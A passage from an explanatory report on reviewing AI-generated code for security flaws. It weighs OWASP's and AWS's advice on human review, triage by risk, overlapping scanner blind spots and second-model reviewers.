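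OWASP says that every change by an agent should have a named human owner and that an AI reviewer's approval doesn't replace a person's. It advises reviewers to open every changed file, because those who concentrate on the requested feature tend to miss changes elsewhere. It also recommends that people write the security tests for logins, permissions and input checks themselves.

OWASP and AWS disagree about how much people need to read. OWASP wants a developer to review and approve all AI-written code before release. AWS would let some low-risk changes through with lighter or fully automated checks, because people who have to approve everything start approving by reflex. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment as before, which supports this concern.

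But sorting changes by risk can fail too. The LSCBench task in which a signing-key password leaked required only nine lines of ordinary-looking settings, which a team could easily have classed as low-risk. A person should review any change that touches passwords, permissions or customers' data, even a short one. AWS sells tools for several of these steps, and its advice rests on engineering judgement rather than on a trial showing that teams that follow it release fewer flaws.

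### Several checks with the same gaps

Outside checks have advantages over relying on the agent that wrote the code. A scanner applies the same rules to every change, and a team can add a rule without waiting for a better model. The checks also cover code written by people.

The volume of code is a much stronger objection to human review than to automated review. At the company in He and colleagues' study, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Even if an AI reviewer doubled that bill, it would cost far less than hiring enough engineers to read everything. The greater burden is the time people spend sorting real flaws from false alarms and testing the repairs, which is why accurate reports matter so much.

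Combining tools helps less when they share blind spots. Suppose a scanner catches 34% of flaws and a second agent catches 70%. If they miss flaws independently, 0.66 · 0.30, or about 20%, get past both. If the agent already catches everything the scanner does, 30% get through and the scanner adds nothing. The large overlap between CodeQL and Semgrep shows that shared blind spots are a practical problem.

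Reviewing code with a different model may help, since the models in LSCBench often secured different tasks. But on some tasks all six models left out the same check, and a second model could easily miss it too unless a person states the rule or a specification includes it. A team may therefore gain more from one reviewed list of security rules than from a third scanner.

A shop owner has no developers to set up any of this. The service that builds the booking page would have to run the scans and the second agent automatically, and ideally attack the finished page before publishing it. The owner could still review the specification if the service wrote it in plain language.
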